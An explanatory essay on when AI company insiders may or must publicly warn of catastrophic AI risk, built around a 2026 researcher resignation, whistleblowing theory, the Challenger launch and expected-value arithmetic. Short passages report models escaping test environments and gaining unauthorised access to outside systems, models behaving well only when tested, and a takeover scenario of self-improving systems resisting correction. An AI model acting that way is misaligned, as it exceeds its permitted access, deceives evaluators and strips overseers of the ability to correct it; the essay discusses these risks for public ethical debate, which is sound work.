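# Whether AI insiders should warn the public when the danger is uncertain and speaking is costly

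## What AI insiders are warning about, and what counts as a warning

Some of the people who build advanced AI systems think their work has a real chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. A few of them have said so publicly. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI company who knows things the public does not. A public warning is a statement by an insider to the press, the public or lawmakers that the company's work may cause grave harm. Ethicists who study whistleblowing have long asked when a person may, or must, speak out against an employer. AI insiders face an unusual form of that question, because they usually cannot prove that the danger exists or say how large it is, and they may lose a great deal by speaking out.

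### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. For most of that time he worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He told Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities.

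He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, but pressed on because they expected any rival who got there first to be less careful. He also thought that preventing a global race might take measures as costly as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

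Coxon narrowed the charge in interviews over the next two days. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), drawing on Coxon's conversations with WIRED and CNN, reported that he also called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said that present AI systems do not yet threaten civilisation. He had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

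Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, and in July nearly 1,400 AI company employees had signed an open letter calling for a slower pace. This time, two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what the departing researcher had said. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and estimated the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

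News reports disagree about Hubinger's estimate. CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) mistakenly gives it as under 10 percent. The text of the post, reproduced in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, has the "greater than" sign, and Nolan also reports a figure greater than 10 percent.

Hubinger agreed only in part. Coxon had written of people who believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while Hubinger's estimate covers the period to about 2036. Hubinger also defended his employer's efforts, which Coxon had called irresponsible. He clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman,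 Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Hubinger helped to review, had found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models then deployed would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. A low risk today is compatible with a risk above 10 percent over ten years, because the larger figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet. For the same reason, no test of an existing model could directly confirm or refute that figure.

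The second colleague, Samuel Marks, leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and said he was posting in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "always been transparent" about the benefits and risks of AI and built its models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. In a statement on 9 September, the company added that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable" way for companies to pace the release of powerful models together. Anthropic does not dispute Hubinger's estimate in either statement as quoted by Gold and colleagues. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Huamani (2026)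 requested comment for the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

All three insiders fear that people will build AI systems they cannot control. Developers train a model by adjusting a vast set of internal numbers until its outputs score well, but a good score does not show what the model will do in situations the training never covered. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Testing offers limited reassurance because models can often tell a test from real use, as Coxon told Mills, and may then behave well only under test. In the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems without permission. Those models were still weak enough for people to stop. The insiders worry that once AI systems do most AI research, each generation would help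 to build a more capable one, perhaps faster than people could check it, until some system could resist correction and gather the money, computing power and access it needed to pursue aims that nobody had chosen. No laboratory had announced a working version of this process by September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), though Anthropic and OpenAI were already using AI to automate parts of model development.

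### Facts, judgements and crimes

Journalists called Coxon a whistleblower, but the label fits him only partly. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) describes a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing in her organisation through her work and reports it to end a particular harmful policy. Coxon wanted to end a practice he thought harmful, but he had uncovered no concealed misconduct. As Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

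His warning was risk testimony, a report of his own and his colleagues' judgement of how likely a catastrophe is. A factual disclosure, by contrast, reveals a specific fact, such as a skipped test or a hidden incident. In August 2026, Gonzales writes, Anthropic reviewed old transcripts and found that in January a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside party's systems during a cybersecurity exercise. This was one of the incidents behind the summer's alarm, and the company published the finding itself. If it had withheld the transcript and an employee had passed it to a newspaper, that would have been a factual disclosure, and outsiders could have checked it by comparing the transcript with the records of the affected systems.

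Nobody can check risk testimony in quite that way. Outsiders can find out whether the speaker is sincere and whether well-placed colleagues agree, and Hubinger and Marks gave Coxon considerable support on both points. But sincerity and agreement don't establish that the shared belief is correct. A sceptical essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects accepts that Coxon was sincere and that many employees hold similar views, but argues that the atmosphere inside the companies distorts their forecasts. Agreement among people who work together is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view independently.

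Warnings often combine facts and judgements. Marks stated a fact, though one already public, when he wrote that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments. His statement that extinction could come within a few years was a judgement, which readers would still need to assess separately after verifying the fact.

An insider who reports a crime, by contrast, alleges that someone broke a particular law, and that law supplies the standard for deciding whether the allegation is true. The crime may threaten nobody's life, as with tax fraud reported by a bookkeeper, and dangerous conduct may be legal, such as skipping a safety test that no law requires. Coxon's thread accused the companies of recklessness in a moral sense and named no offence. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a bill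 before the New York City Council that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that follow from violations they report. A warning like Coxon's would not qualify for a share because it identifies no violation.

### Where an insider can take a concern

An insider can report internally, report to a supervisory authority, or go public. Boot notes that going public raises the most ethical questions.

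Internal reporting means telling a manager, a safety team or the board. These people can see the full evidence, including material the company has good reason to keep confidential, and they can change a plan quickly. But they also work for, or answer for, the organisation whose plan is in dispute. This is a particular difficulty for complaints like Coxon's, because by his own account Anthropic's staff already knew the danger, and telling them again would have added little.

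A regulator is outside the company and may have the power to demand documents and order changes while keeping sensitive details private. Reporting to one only works if some authority is responsible for the danger. According to Gold and colleagues, AI companies in the United States were more or less policing themselves in September 2026, and the White House had moved only towards a voluntary framework for reviewing certain models before launch. Regulators can also act more easily on facts than on judgements. An inspector can ask for the results of a test that a company claims to have run, but it is much less clear how to act on one researcher's belief that the odds of extinction are above 10 percent.

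Going public includes speaking to the press, posting on social media and testifying openly to lawmakers. Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted his thread, and he was due to testify on 5 October at a New York City Council hearing alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A public warning reaches the people who would be harmed and have had no say in the risk. It also reaches competitors, investors and anyone who might misuse a technical detail, and the speaker cannot take it back.

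### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Some dangers have a known probability. Suppose an engineer runs a valve through 10,000 test cycles and it fails in 12. The engineer does not know whether the valve will fail tomorrow, but knows the approximate chance, and another engineer with the same records would reach about the same figure.

Hubinger's figure is not based on such a record, because nobody has built a superintelligence. It expresses a degree of belief. One way to give such a number meaning is to imagine bets. A person who thinks rain tomorrow is more than 10 percent likely would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a ten-sided die lands on 1. Thinking in bets makes the number understandable and lets people compare their opinions, but the number is still not a measurement, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*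 points out about this estimate.

Other informed people give very different answers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that run to 10 or 20 percent and sometimes far higher, while the essay in Interconnects treats complete extinction as too unlikely to be worth discussing. The essay takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological dangers seriously, but it expects recursive self-improvement to slow down because people remain a bottleneck in building models and AI abilities are very uneven. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he also thinks that companies are endangering the public by giving hacking tools to agents that run for days without supervision.

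The two sides disagree about how AI progress works, and therefore about which evidence is relevant, so more arithmetic would not resolve their dispute. When informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on a method for finding them, they face deep uncertainty. They then cannot use the ordinary procedure of multiplying an agreed probability by the size of the harm and comparing the result with the cost of acting. Deep uncertainty does not imply that the danger is small or large, or that all guesses are equally good.

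### Permitted, required or beyond duty

"Should the insider speak?" can mean more than one thing. An act is permitted if doing it is not wrong. Some permitted acts are also required, which means that not doing them is wrong. An act is supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty, so a person can decline to do it without doing wrong.

Whistleblowing needs a justification even to be permissible. Boot observes that people often regard it as *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real reason against it, even if other reasons outweigh it. An insider who speaks may break a promise of confidentiality or let down colleagues who trusted them. If the reasons for speaking outweigh these, the insider may speak. Whether they must speak is a further question, which depends partly on the risk to them. Employers demote and fire whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers go to prison. Such a risk might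 make speaking supererogatory (good but not required) when it would otherwise be a duty.

If Coxon was permitted to say what he said in the September case, it does not follow that Hubinger and Marks would have done wrong by staying silent, or that colleagues who posted nothing did wrong. That would follow only if there was a duty to speak and it applied to them too. Boot also remarks that the public tends to see whistleblowers as either traitors or heroes. Calling them traitors denies that they were permitted to speak, and calling them heroes usually assumes that they did more than they had to. Neither description fits someone who spoke because it was plainly their duty.

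An insider who is deciding whether to speak therefore has to answer these questions:

1. Is the evidence strong enough to take outside the company?
2. If nobody can establish the probability, how much should an unknown chance of an enormous harm count?
3. How much difference would one more warning make?
4. What will speaking cost the insider?
5. Can speaking still be a duty at that price?
6. What harm will the warning do if it is mistaken, or if it comes at the wrong moment?
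7. Is it better to speak alone, with others or anonymously, or to keep quiet?
8. What protection does the law give to someone who cannot prove the danger?
9. How far does uncertainty excuse an insider who stays silent, or one who sounds an alarm that turns out to be false?

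## How strong the evidence must be before going public

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer in the early 1980s, with engineers in mind who think their company's product is unsafe. Ethicists call the view associated with him the standard theory: the prospect of preventing serious harm is what justifies whistleblowing. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his own wording, which he offers "as a rule of thumb". An engineer may go public if:

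1. the harm that the product will do is serious and considerable;
2. the engineer has told superiors about the concern; and
3. the immediate superiors have given no satisfaction, and the engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

For going public to be a moral obligation, two more conditions must hold:

4. the engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
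5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

On De George's account, convincing evidence is a condition for the duty to speak but not for permission, so an engineer who lacks it may speak but does not have to. Summaries often omit this distinction. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, lists documented evidence alongside the first three conditions and says the whistleblower "must" have it. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* lists all five conditions without saying which apply to permission and which to duty. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching page that draws on a 1990 text by De George, keeps the distinction. It is important for AI insiders because someone who can offer only a judgement about the future is free to choose under De George's conditions, but would have to keep quiet if permission required documented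 proof.

De George's phrasing also matters. Engineers may go public "if" the first three conditions hold, which leaves room for other grounds on which they may speak. The last two "have to be fulfilled" before there is an obligation. An insider who falls short of the conditions for permission has therefore not been shown to act wrongly, whereas one without convincing evidence has no duty to speak, at least on De George's theory. (Michael Davis, its best-known critic, thinks the duty comes from somewhere else entirely.)

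The usual reason for holding whistleblowers to a standard of evidence is that whistleblowing breaches a duty of loyalty to the employer and may hurt the organisation and the people who work there. *A New Whistleblower Ethic (Part 1)* (2016), a blog post by a whistleblower who had reported the nonprofit HomeFirst, cites Hoffman and Schwartz's commentary on De George, *The Morality of Whistleblowing* (2015), for this argument. The blogger replies that employees owe no loyalty to a company that can dismiss them at will and punishes dissent. Even someone who rejects that reply can accept that the standard should depend on what the speaker breaches. An employee who hands over confidential files needs a strong justification. Coxon revealed no secrets, so he had less to justify, although colleagues could still suffer if he was wrong.

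### Conditions for products, applied to a forecast

De George writes of harm that a product *will* do. That is a reasonable demand for mass-produced goods, but taken literally it rules out nearly every warning about a one-off disaster. Suppose a fault in a car kills one owner in 100,000, and the company sells a million cars. Nobody can say which owners will die, but the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is less than one in 20,000. An AI catastrophe would happen once or not at all, so there are no repeated cases to make harm nearly certain. Even Hubinger, with his estimate of more than 10 percent, may well think that a catastrophe probably won't happen.

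Other versions of the conditions are looser, and they lead to different conclusions about the same estimate. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)* requires a "substantial threat" of serious harm. A one-in-ten chance of mass death surely meets that, since few people would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing. Novakovic's version of the evidence condition refers to a "serious and likely danger", and if "likely" means more likely than not, a 10 percent chance is too low. "Substantial threat" is the better wording for dangers that can occur only once, because a rule that made people wait until disaster was probable would forbid most warnings while they could still help.

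People who say insiders must exhaust internal channels before going public assume that leaders do not know about the danger or have not faced it. By Coxon's account, staff at Anthropic already knew. But raising the matter internally can still inform the insider, because a manager may know of a safeguard or an unpublished test that the insider has never seen. The insider can also ask for something definite, such as the release of a test result. If the company refuses, the insider can report the refusal, which is better evidence than a general feeling that nobody is listening.

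Few ethicists require whistleblowers to exhaust every other channel before going public. TU Delft's course asks them to take only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and to themselves. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015), which discusses leaks of classified information, requires people to try lawful routes first "unless they would be useless". *A Justification of Whistleblowing* (Kumar and Santoro) quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok, who allows a person to skip the usual channels if they do not apply to the problem, if there is no time, or if the institution would silence the complaint. The exception for urgency helps AI insiders less than it might seem to, because someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years usually has a few weeks to write to the board. It is stronger when a particular decision is close, such as whether to start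 a training run that the insider thinks should not begin.

De George's evidence condition is the hardest to meet. It requires documents that would convince an impartial observer that the insider's view is correct and that the company's policy is wrong. No document could at present convince every impartial observer that the chance of extinction exceeds 10 percent, because informed people with no stake in the matter disagree about how to estimate it. But the policy may be wrong even if that estimate is too high. An observer who put the risk at 1 percent could still think that a private company has no right to impose it on people who never agreed to it. To persuade such an observer, an insider would do better to argue only that the risk is high enough to make the policy wrong than to defend the highest estimate they believe.

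*A New Whistleblower Ethic (Part 1)* warns that evidence "is seldom as clear and convincing as it initially seems to the whistleblower". Even when documents look decisive, the employer may call them confidential, interpret them differently or produce contrary evidence. All three responses are easy for an AI company, whose test results depend on technical choices that outsiders rarely see. Partly for such reasons, whistleblower statutes often require a reasonable belief rather than proof.

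De George's remaining requirement is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm. An AI insider would need to forecast both the catastrophe and how companies and governments would react to a warning. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)* gives a milder 1990 version, which requires a reasonable chance of success. Combined with the evidence condition, either version would seldom oblige anyone to give risk testimony. De George's theory would permit such testimony if a substantial threat is enough and the insider has made a real attempt to raise the matter internally.

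### Truthfulness, evidence and the harm test

Unlike De George, Kumar and Santoro require adequate evidence before a person may speak at all. They write about people who reveal government secrets, such as Edward Snowden, so their account needs some adapting for corporate insiders. They treat a disclosure as an act of communication that is permissible only if the speaker is as informative as possible for the audience in question, discloses nothing known to be false, and discloses nothing that lacks adequate evidence. By evidence they mean documents or anything else that can pass a fact-check. These constraints closely match the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for ordinary conversation.

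Whether a warning about risk meets the evidence constraint depends largely on how the insider phrases it. "The chance of extinction is above 10 percent" would not pass a fact-check, but "I believe the chance is above 10 percent" would, provided that the insider believes it. If nothing else were required, anyone could meet the constraint by putting "I believe" in front of a wild guess. But insiders must also be as informative as possible, and a bare statement of belief tells the public very little. An insider who could explain the grounds for the belief, and doesn't, has not met this second requirement.

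Kumar and Santoro also require the right kind of intent, for which they propose a "harm test". The whistleblower compares the harm she expects to suffer from speaking with the advantage she expects to gain. If the harm is greater, the disclosure is justified at first sight, even if some of her motives are bad. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later, which counts in his favour, but a full comparison would also include anything he stood to gain from attention or future work.

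That inequality does not include the size or probability of the public danger. The test therefore helps judge whether the speaker is acting in good faith, but not whether the warning is true, since a person may sacrifice a career over a mistaken belief. Kumar and Santoro say that passing is not sufficient. A whistleblower can pass and still achieve nothing, for instance by reporting corruption to a committee that is involved in it. Someone else may act purely for revenge or reward and yet bring criminals to justice.

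Kumar and Santoro's remaining requirement is that the information should serve the public interest, which they explain in terms of an injustice, or a violation of a civil or political right, that some members of the public do not know about. An AI company that hid a dangerous incident from the people it affected could fit that description. A warning that repeats what the company's leaders have said openly fits it less well, unless the public has not realized that the leaders mean it. Kumar and Santoro add that disclosure is "demanded", not just permissible, when nobody else has the information. That would apply to the only witness of a falsified test, but rarely to an insider's fear of catastrophe, since other insiders have already voiced the same fear in public.

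### Certain of the fact, unsure of the outcome

An insider can be certain of a fact without knowing whether it will lead to a catastrophe. Engineers have faced this problem before. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered the case of an engineer who knew of a failure to meet legal minimum standards and then learned of a public hearing on the matter. The board held that his duty to the public was paramount. In a later case, it contrasted that engineer, who had information "within his personal knowledge", with one who faced what was, "in his personal opinion", a possible serious risk.

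The earlier engineer also had the advantage of not having to prove that anyone would be hurt, because the board presumed that a failure to meet the legal minimum was bad for public health and safety. Where the law sets a standard, someone who shows a breach has less left to prove about the danger. AI insiders mostly lack such a standard, so they have to argue separately that what they disclosed matters.

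| What the insider says | What would establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model failed a safety test | The test record, or a repeat of the test by outsiders | Whether the failure would lead to harm in real use |
| The company has no plan for controlling superintelligence | Internal documents, testimony from the staff responsible, and the company's inability to produce a plan on request | Whether a plan will exist by the time anyone needs one |
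| Senior colleagues fear extinction | A survey, signed statements or internal messages | Whether those colleagues are right |
| Extinction is more than 10 percent likely within a decade | No available record; arguments and a history of good forecasts can lend support | Whether it will happen, and what risk is acceptable |

The claim that the company has no plan is unusual because no single document can show that something does not exist. But the company can easily refute the claim by publishing the plan, and if it does not, the claim becomes more credible. Hubinger's position as head of alignment science also makes the claim more credible, since he would probably know of a plan if there were one.

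Another NSPE case shows that a person can inform the public without making a forecast. An engineer recommended more safety testing of a new consumer product, the company refused because of cost and delay, and the engineer resigned. A year later, a government agency announced a public hearing on safety standards for such products. The engineer could tell the hearing that he had asked for more testing and that the company had refused, and both statements would be true even if the product was safe.

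People can agree on such facts and still disagree about the danger, because an estimate of catastrophe usually combines several judgements. Suppose an insider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40 percent chance that its makers then fail to control it, and a 50 percent chance that this failure ends in catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives 10 percent. A sceptic who accepts the last two figures but puts the chance of superintelligence at 2 percent gets 0.4 percent, which is 25 times lower. Proof that the company has no plan bears on whether its makers could control a superintelligence, but these two people disagree about whether anyone will build one.

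An honest statement of confidence should show the audience where such disagreements lie. It should specify the event, the period and any conditions, since "catastrophe" might mean extinction or something much smaller. Hubinger's estimate has an event and a period, and he later clarified that it concerns future systems. The insider should also say that the number is a judgement, and which parts of it rest on what they saw, what they inferred, or what colleagues told them. If the colleagues who agree have all read the same documents and talk to each other every day, the insider should say so. They should also mention informed people who disagree, any financial interest, and what evidence would change the estimate. A range is more honest than a single figure if the insider's own view moves between 3 and 30 percent from week to week.

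Coxon made the accusation in a thread but didn't distinguish what he had seen at Anthropic from what he feared until later interviews. Readers who saw only the thread could easily have thought he had witnessed what he feared. The observation and the fear are compatible, and together they make a more useful warning than the accusation alone.

Belief without proof can justify some acts more easily than others. NSPE describes an early ruling that a group of engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it for as long as they held that belief. Sincere conviction is enough to justify such a refusal because it mainly affects the engineer and the employer. A public accusation may injure other people, so it requires stronger evidence. By that standard, Coxon needed less evidence to resign than to call his employers reckless.

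### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The presidential commission that investigated the accident traced it to a joint in the right solid rocket motor, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the motors, had feared this for months and tried to stop the launch the evening before.

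Each motor came in segments, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between them. When the motor ignited, the pressure inside widened the gap at the joint slightly, and the rubber had to spring back at once to fill it. Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly. In January 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, helped inspect the motors from what was then the coldest launch, with the seals at about 53°F (12°C). He found that a lot of hot gas had blown past the seals. In laboratory tests that year, engineers compressed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when they ended the test after ten minutes.

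Boisjoly then wrote a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, asking for a team to work on the joint as its top priority. He expressed his "honest and very real fear" that otherwise "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". He did not claim to know which flight would be lost or to have a figure for the risk.

On 27 January 1986 the forecast was for an overnight low of 18°F (−8°C). Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that Thiokol's engineers spent the day persuading their own managers to oppose any launch below 53°F, and that the company took this recommendation into an evening teleconference with NASA. TU Delft's *the challenger launch decision*, a role-play exercise based on the meeting, puts the number of participants at 34, in three places.

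The engineers could not prove their case. Fifty-three degrees was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and nobody had measured the temperature at which the joint would fail. A launch at 75°F had also suffered blow-by, so warm weather did not guarantee a good seal. The laboratory tests had used plates rather than a burning rocket motor. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation on grounds like these. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, and the company withdrew its objection although its engineers still opposed the launch.

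Normally a contractor had to show NASA that it was safe to fly, and any serious doubt meant waiting. That evening the engineers had to show that it was *unsafe*. Boisjoly had never known NASA to argue this way. The evidence was too weak to prove that the flight was safe or unsafe, so the decision depended on who had to prove their case. Challenger flew, though under the usual rule the same knowledge of the rubber would have kept it on the ground.

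Better use of the existing records would have helped. The managers looked only at the flights with damaged seals, which had occurred across the whole range of temperatures, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without damage. Heat damage had appeared on three of the 20 launches with the seals at 66°F or above, and on all four with the seals at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference and the damage had occurred on seven of the 24 flights at random, the chance of those seven including all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. This calculation overstates the evidence a little, because the Commission drew its temperature line after seeing the results. Still, the evidence could convince an impartial observer that cold harmed the seals. It could not show that the next launch would end in disaster, since all four cold flights had returned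 safely.

The engineers could therefore have made a strong case without predicting a disaster. They could have said that every cold launch had damaged the seals, that the next would be far colder than any before it, and that nobody had shown the joint would hold. People who fear advanced AI can sometimes argue similarly. By publishing its 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic accepted that a developer should make the case for safety. An insider may be able to prove that nobody has made a safety case for the next generation of systems, even without proof that those systems will be dangerous.

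The comparison is imperfect because the shuttle engineers could point to a departure from their programme's established practice of reviewing each flight for safety. There is no comparable agreement on what a developer of superintelligence must show. Demanding complete proof of safety would stop almost any new technology, since nobody can rule out every failure. An insider who appeals to the burden of proof should therefore say what evidence of safety would be enough.

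Hours before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers told their superiors that they opposed it. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation against launching or the engineers' continuing opposition, and judged it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Calling those officials might have worked better than calling a newspaper. This is a good argument for De George's insistence on internal channels, but it is weaker where the people in charge already know about the danger.

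The explosion proved the engineers right about the joint, but the quality of their evidence on 27 January did not depend on what happened the next morning. Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, observes that we pity an employee who loses a job for warning about a product that turns out to be safe, and envy one who prevents a disaster. Yet both may have had equally good reasons. Boisjoly's warning would have been just as reasonable if Challenger had landed safely, but many people would have remembered him as the man who tried to delay the launch over nothing.

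### Whether a greater harm lowers the bar

A person who smells gas does not wait for proof before waking the neighbours. The same reasoning seems to favour a lower standard of evidence for larger harms, and simple algebra supports it. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the warning, *r* the fraction of that probability that the warning removes, *H* the size of the harm, and *F* the harm that the warning itself does to other people. Leaving aside the insider's own costs, the warning does more good than harm on average if *prH* is greater than *F*, which means that

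*p* > *F* / (*rH*).

Suppose a warning does one unit of harm and would remove a tenth of the danger. If the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, the warning is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 10 percent. If the catastrophe would do 10,000 units, the probability need only be above 0.1 percent.

NASA could have delayed the Challenger launch until a warmer day and tested the joint further. But conclusive evidence of a catastrophe that kills everyone, or permanently takes control away from people, may arrive only when the catastrophe happens. In that case, a rule requiring conclusive evidence would forbid any warning early enough to help.

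There are serious objections, though, to requiring less evidence when the predicted harm is greater. Whoever describes the worst outcome would have the least to prove. Someone who announces the end of humanity would need almost no evidence, far less than an engineer who reports a cracked valve. People on opposite sides could also claim the same exemption. One insider might warn that racing towards superintelligence will kill everyone, and another that slowing down will hand the lead to a reckless rival who will kill everyone. If the size of the harm excuses both from producing evidence, the public has no way to choose between them.

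*F* may also grow with *H*, because a more frightening warning tends to bring demands for more drastic action, which does more damage if the warning is mistaken. If *F* rises in proportion to *H*, the threshold does not fall. Under deep uncertainty there is also no agreed value of *p* to compare with the threshold, so an insider who uses the formula is comparing a private guess with a number that is itself partly guesswork.

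A related objection is that any one insider knows too little. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, whose argument Kumar and Santoro discuss, holds that someone who leaks national security secrets cannot foresee the consequences or know all the constraints officials faced, and that a leak without this knowledge is unjustified. Kumar and Santoro answer that this is too demanding, because no choice made under uncertainty could meet the requirement. They would relax the requirement to know the consequences for someone who has evidence of a crime or a gross violation of a right, but would still require the disclosure to be truthful. Their reply helps an AI insider with a hidden test result much more than one who has only a forecast.

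Much of this dispute comes from confusing how likely a harm must be to justify a warning with how strong the evidence must be to claim that the harm will occur. People fasten their seat belts because there is a small chance of a crash, without believing that they will crash. Similarly, a larger harm can make a warning worth giving at a lower probability, but its size is not evidence that it will occur and doesn't justify sounding surer than the evidence allows. An insider who thinks the chance of extinction is 2 percent may have a good reason to speak, and should include that estimate in the warning.

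The evidence required also depends on what the insider asks for. Boisjoly and his colleagues wanted to delay the launch until the weather was warmer. If they were wrong, NASA would lose some time and money, so even modest evidence justified the request. Coxon mentioned a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would do far more damage if the danger turned out not to be real. An insider who is uncertain about the danger therefore has a much stronger case for requesting independent inspection of a company's tests than for requesting a ban.

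## Weighing an unknown chance of an enormous harm

An insider with enough evidence for an honest statement still has to decide whether making it is worth the harm it may do. The comparison of *prH* with *F* left out what speaking costs the insider. Let *C* be that cost, in the same unit as the other harms, and let *M* be the extra weight that the insider may give it, a number no smaller than 1. Then speaking is:

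- permissible when *prH* > *F*;
- best from an impartial standpoint, which counts the insider's losses exactly as much as a stranger's, when *prH* > *F* + *C*;
- required when *prH* > *F* + *MC*.

If *prH* lies between *F* and *F* + *C*, the insider would lose more by speaking than everyone else would gain on balance, but may still speak, because people are allowed to make sacrifices larger than the benefit to others. If *prH* lies between *F* + *C* and *F* + *MC*, speaking is good but not required. This second range is empty if *M* is 1, and whether morality allows a larger *M* is a separate dispute.

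These inequalities are only a way to lay out the decision, not an established philosophical theory. They leave out promises of confidentiality and the rules of truthful disclosure, which may forbid a warning even when the inequalities support one. They also assume that harms to different people can be added together, which some moral philosophers deny, and that the loss of a career can be measured on the same scale as the loss of lives.

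### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive has a 5 percent chance of happening. The expected number of deaths is then 400 million. If one warning cuts that chance by a millionth of its value, to 4.999995 percent, the expected saving is 400 lives. If it cuts the chance by only a billionth of its value, the expected saving is 0.4 of a life. These expected numbers are averages over all possible outcomes, including the very few in which the warning saves everyone and the many in which it changes nothing.

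The table gives the expected number of lives saved for other values of *p* and *r*.

| Fraction of the danger removed (*r*) | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 80 | 400 | 2,000 |
| One in ten million | 8 | 40 | 200 |
| One in a billion | 0.08 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Minus one in ten million (the warning backfires) | −8 | −40 | −200 |

To compare these with the harm from speaking, suppose, for illustration, that the warning harms other people by the equivalent of 20 deaths and the insider by the equivalent of half a death, and that *M* is 100. Speaking is then permissible if it saves more than 20 expected lives, impartially best if it saves more than 20.5, and required if it saves more than 70. With *p* at 5 percent, an insider whose warning removes a millionth of the danger must speak. One whose warning removes a ten-millionth would do well to speak but need not,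 and one whose warning removes a billionth should keep quiet.

Moving *p* from 1 to 25 percent multiplies the result by 25. Moving *r* from a billionth to a millionth multiplies it by 1,000, and a negative *r* reverses the conclusion. On these figures *r* matters more than *p*, although public argument about AI warnings is mostly about *p*. *p* still matters because informed people's estimates of it differ by much more than 25-fold. Evidence about *r* comes from what earlier warnings achieved.

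### How far estimates of the danger differ

The most cited figures come from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

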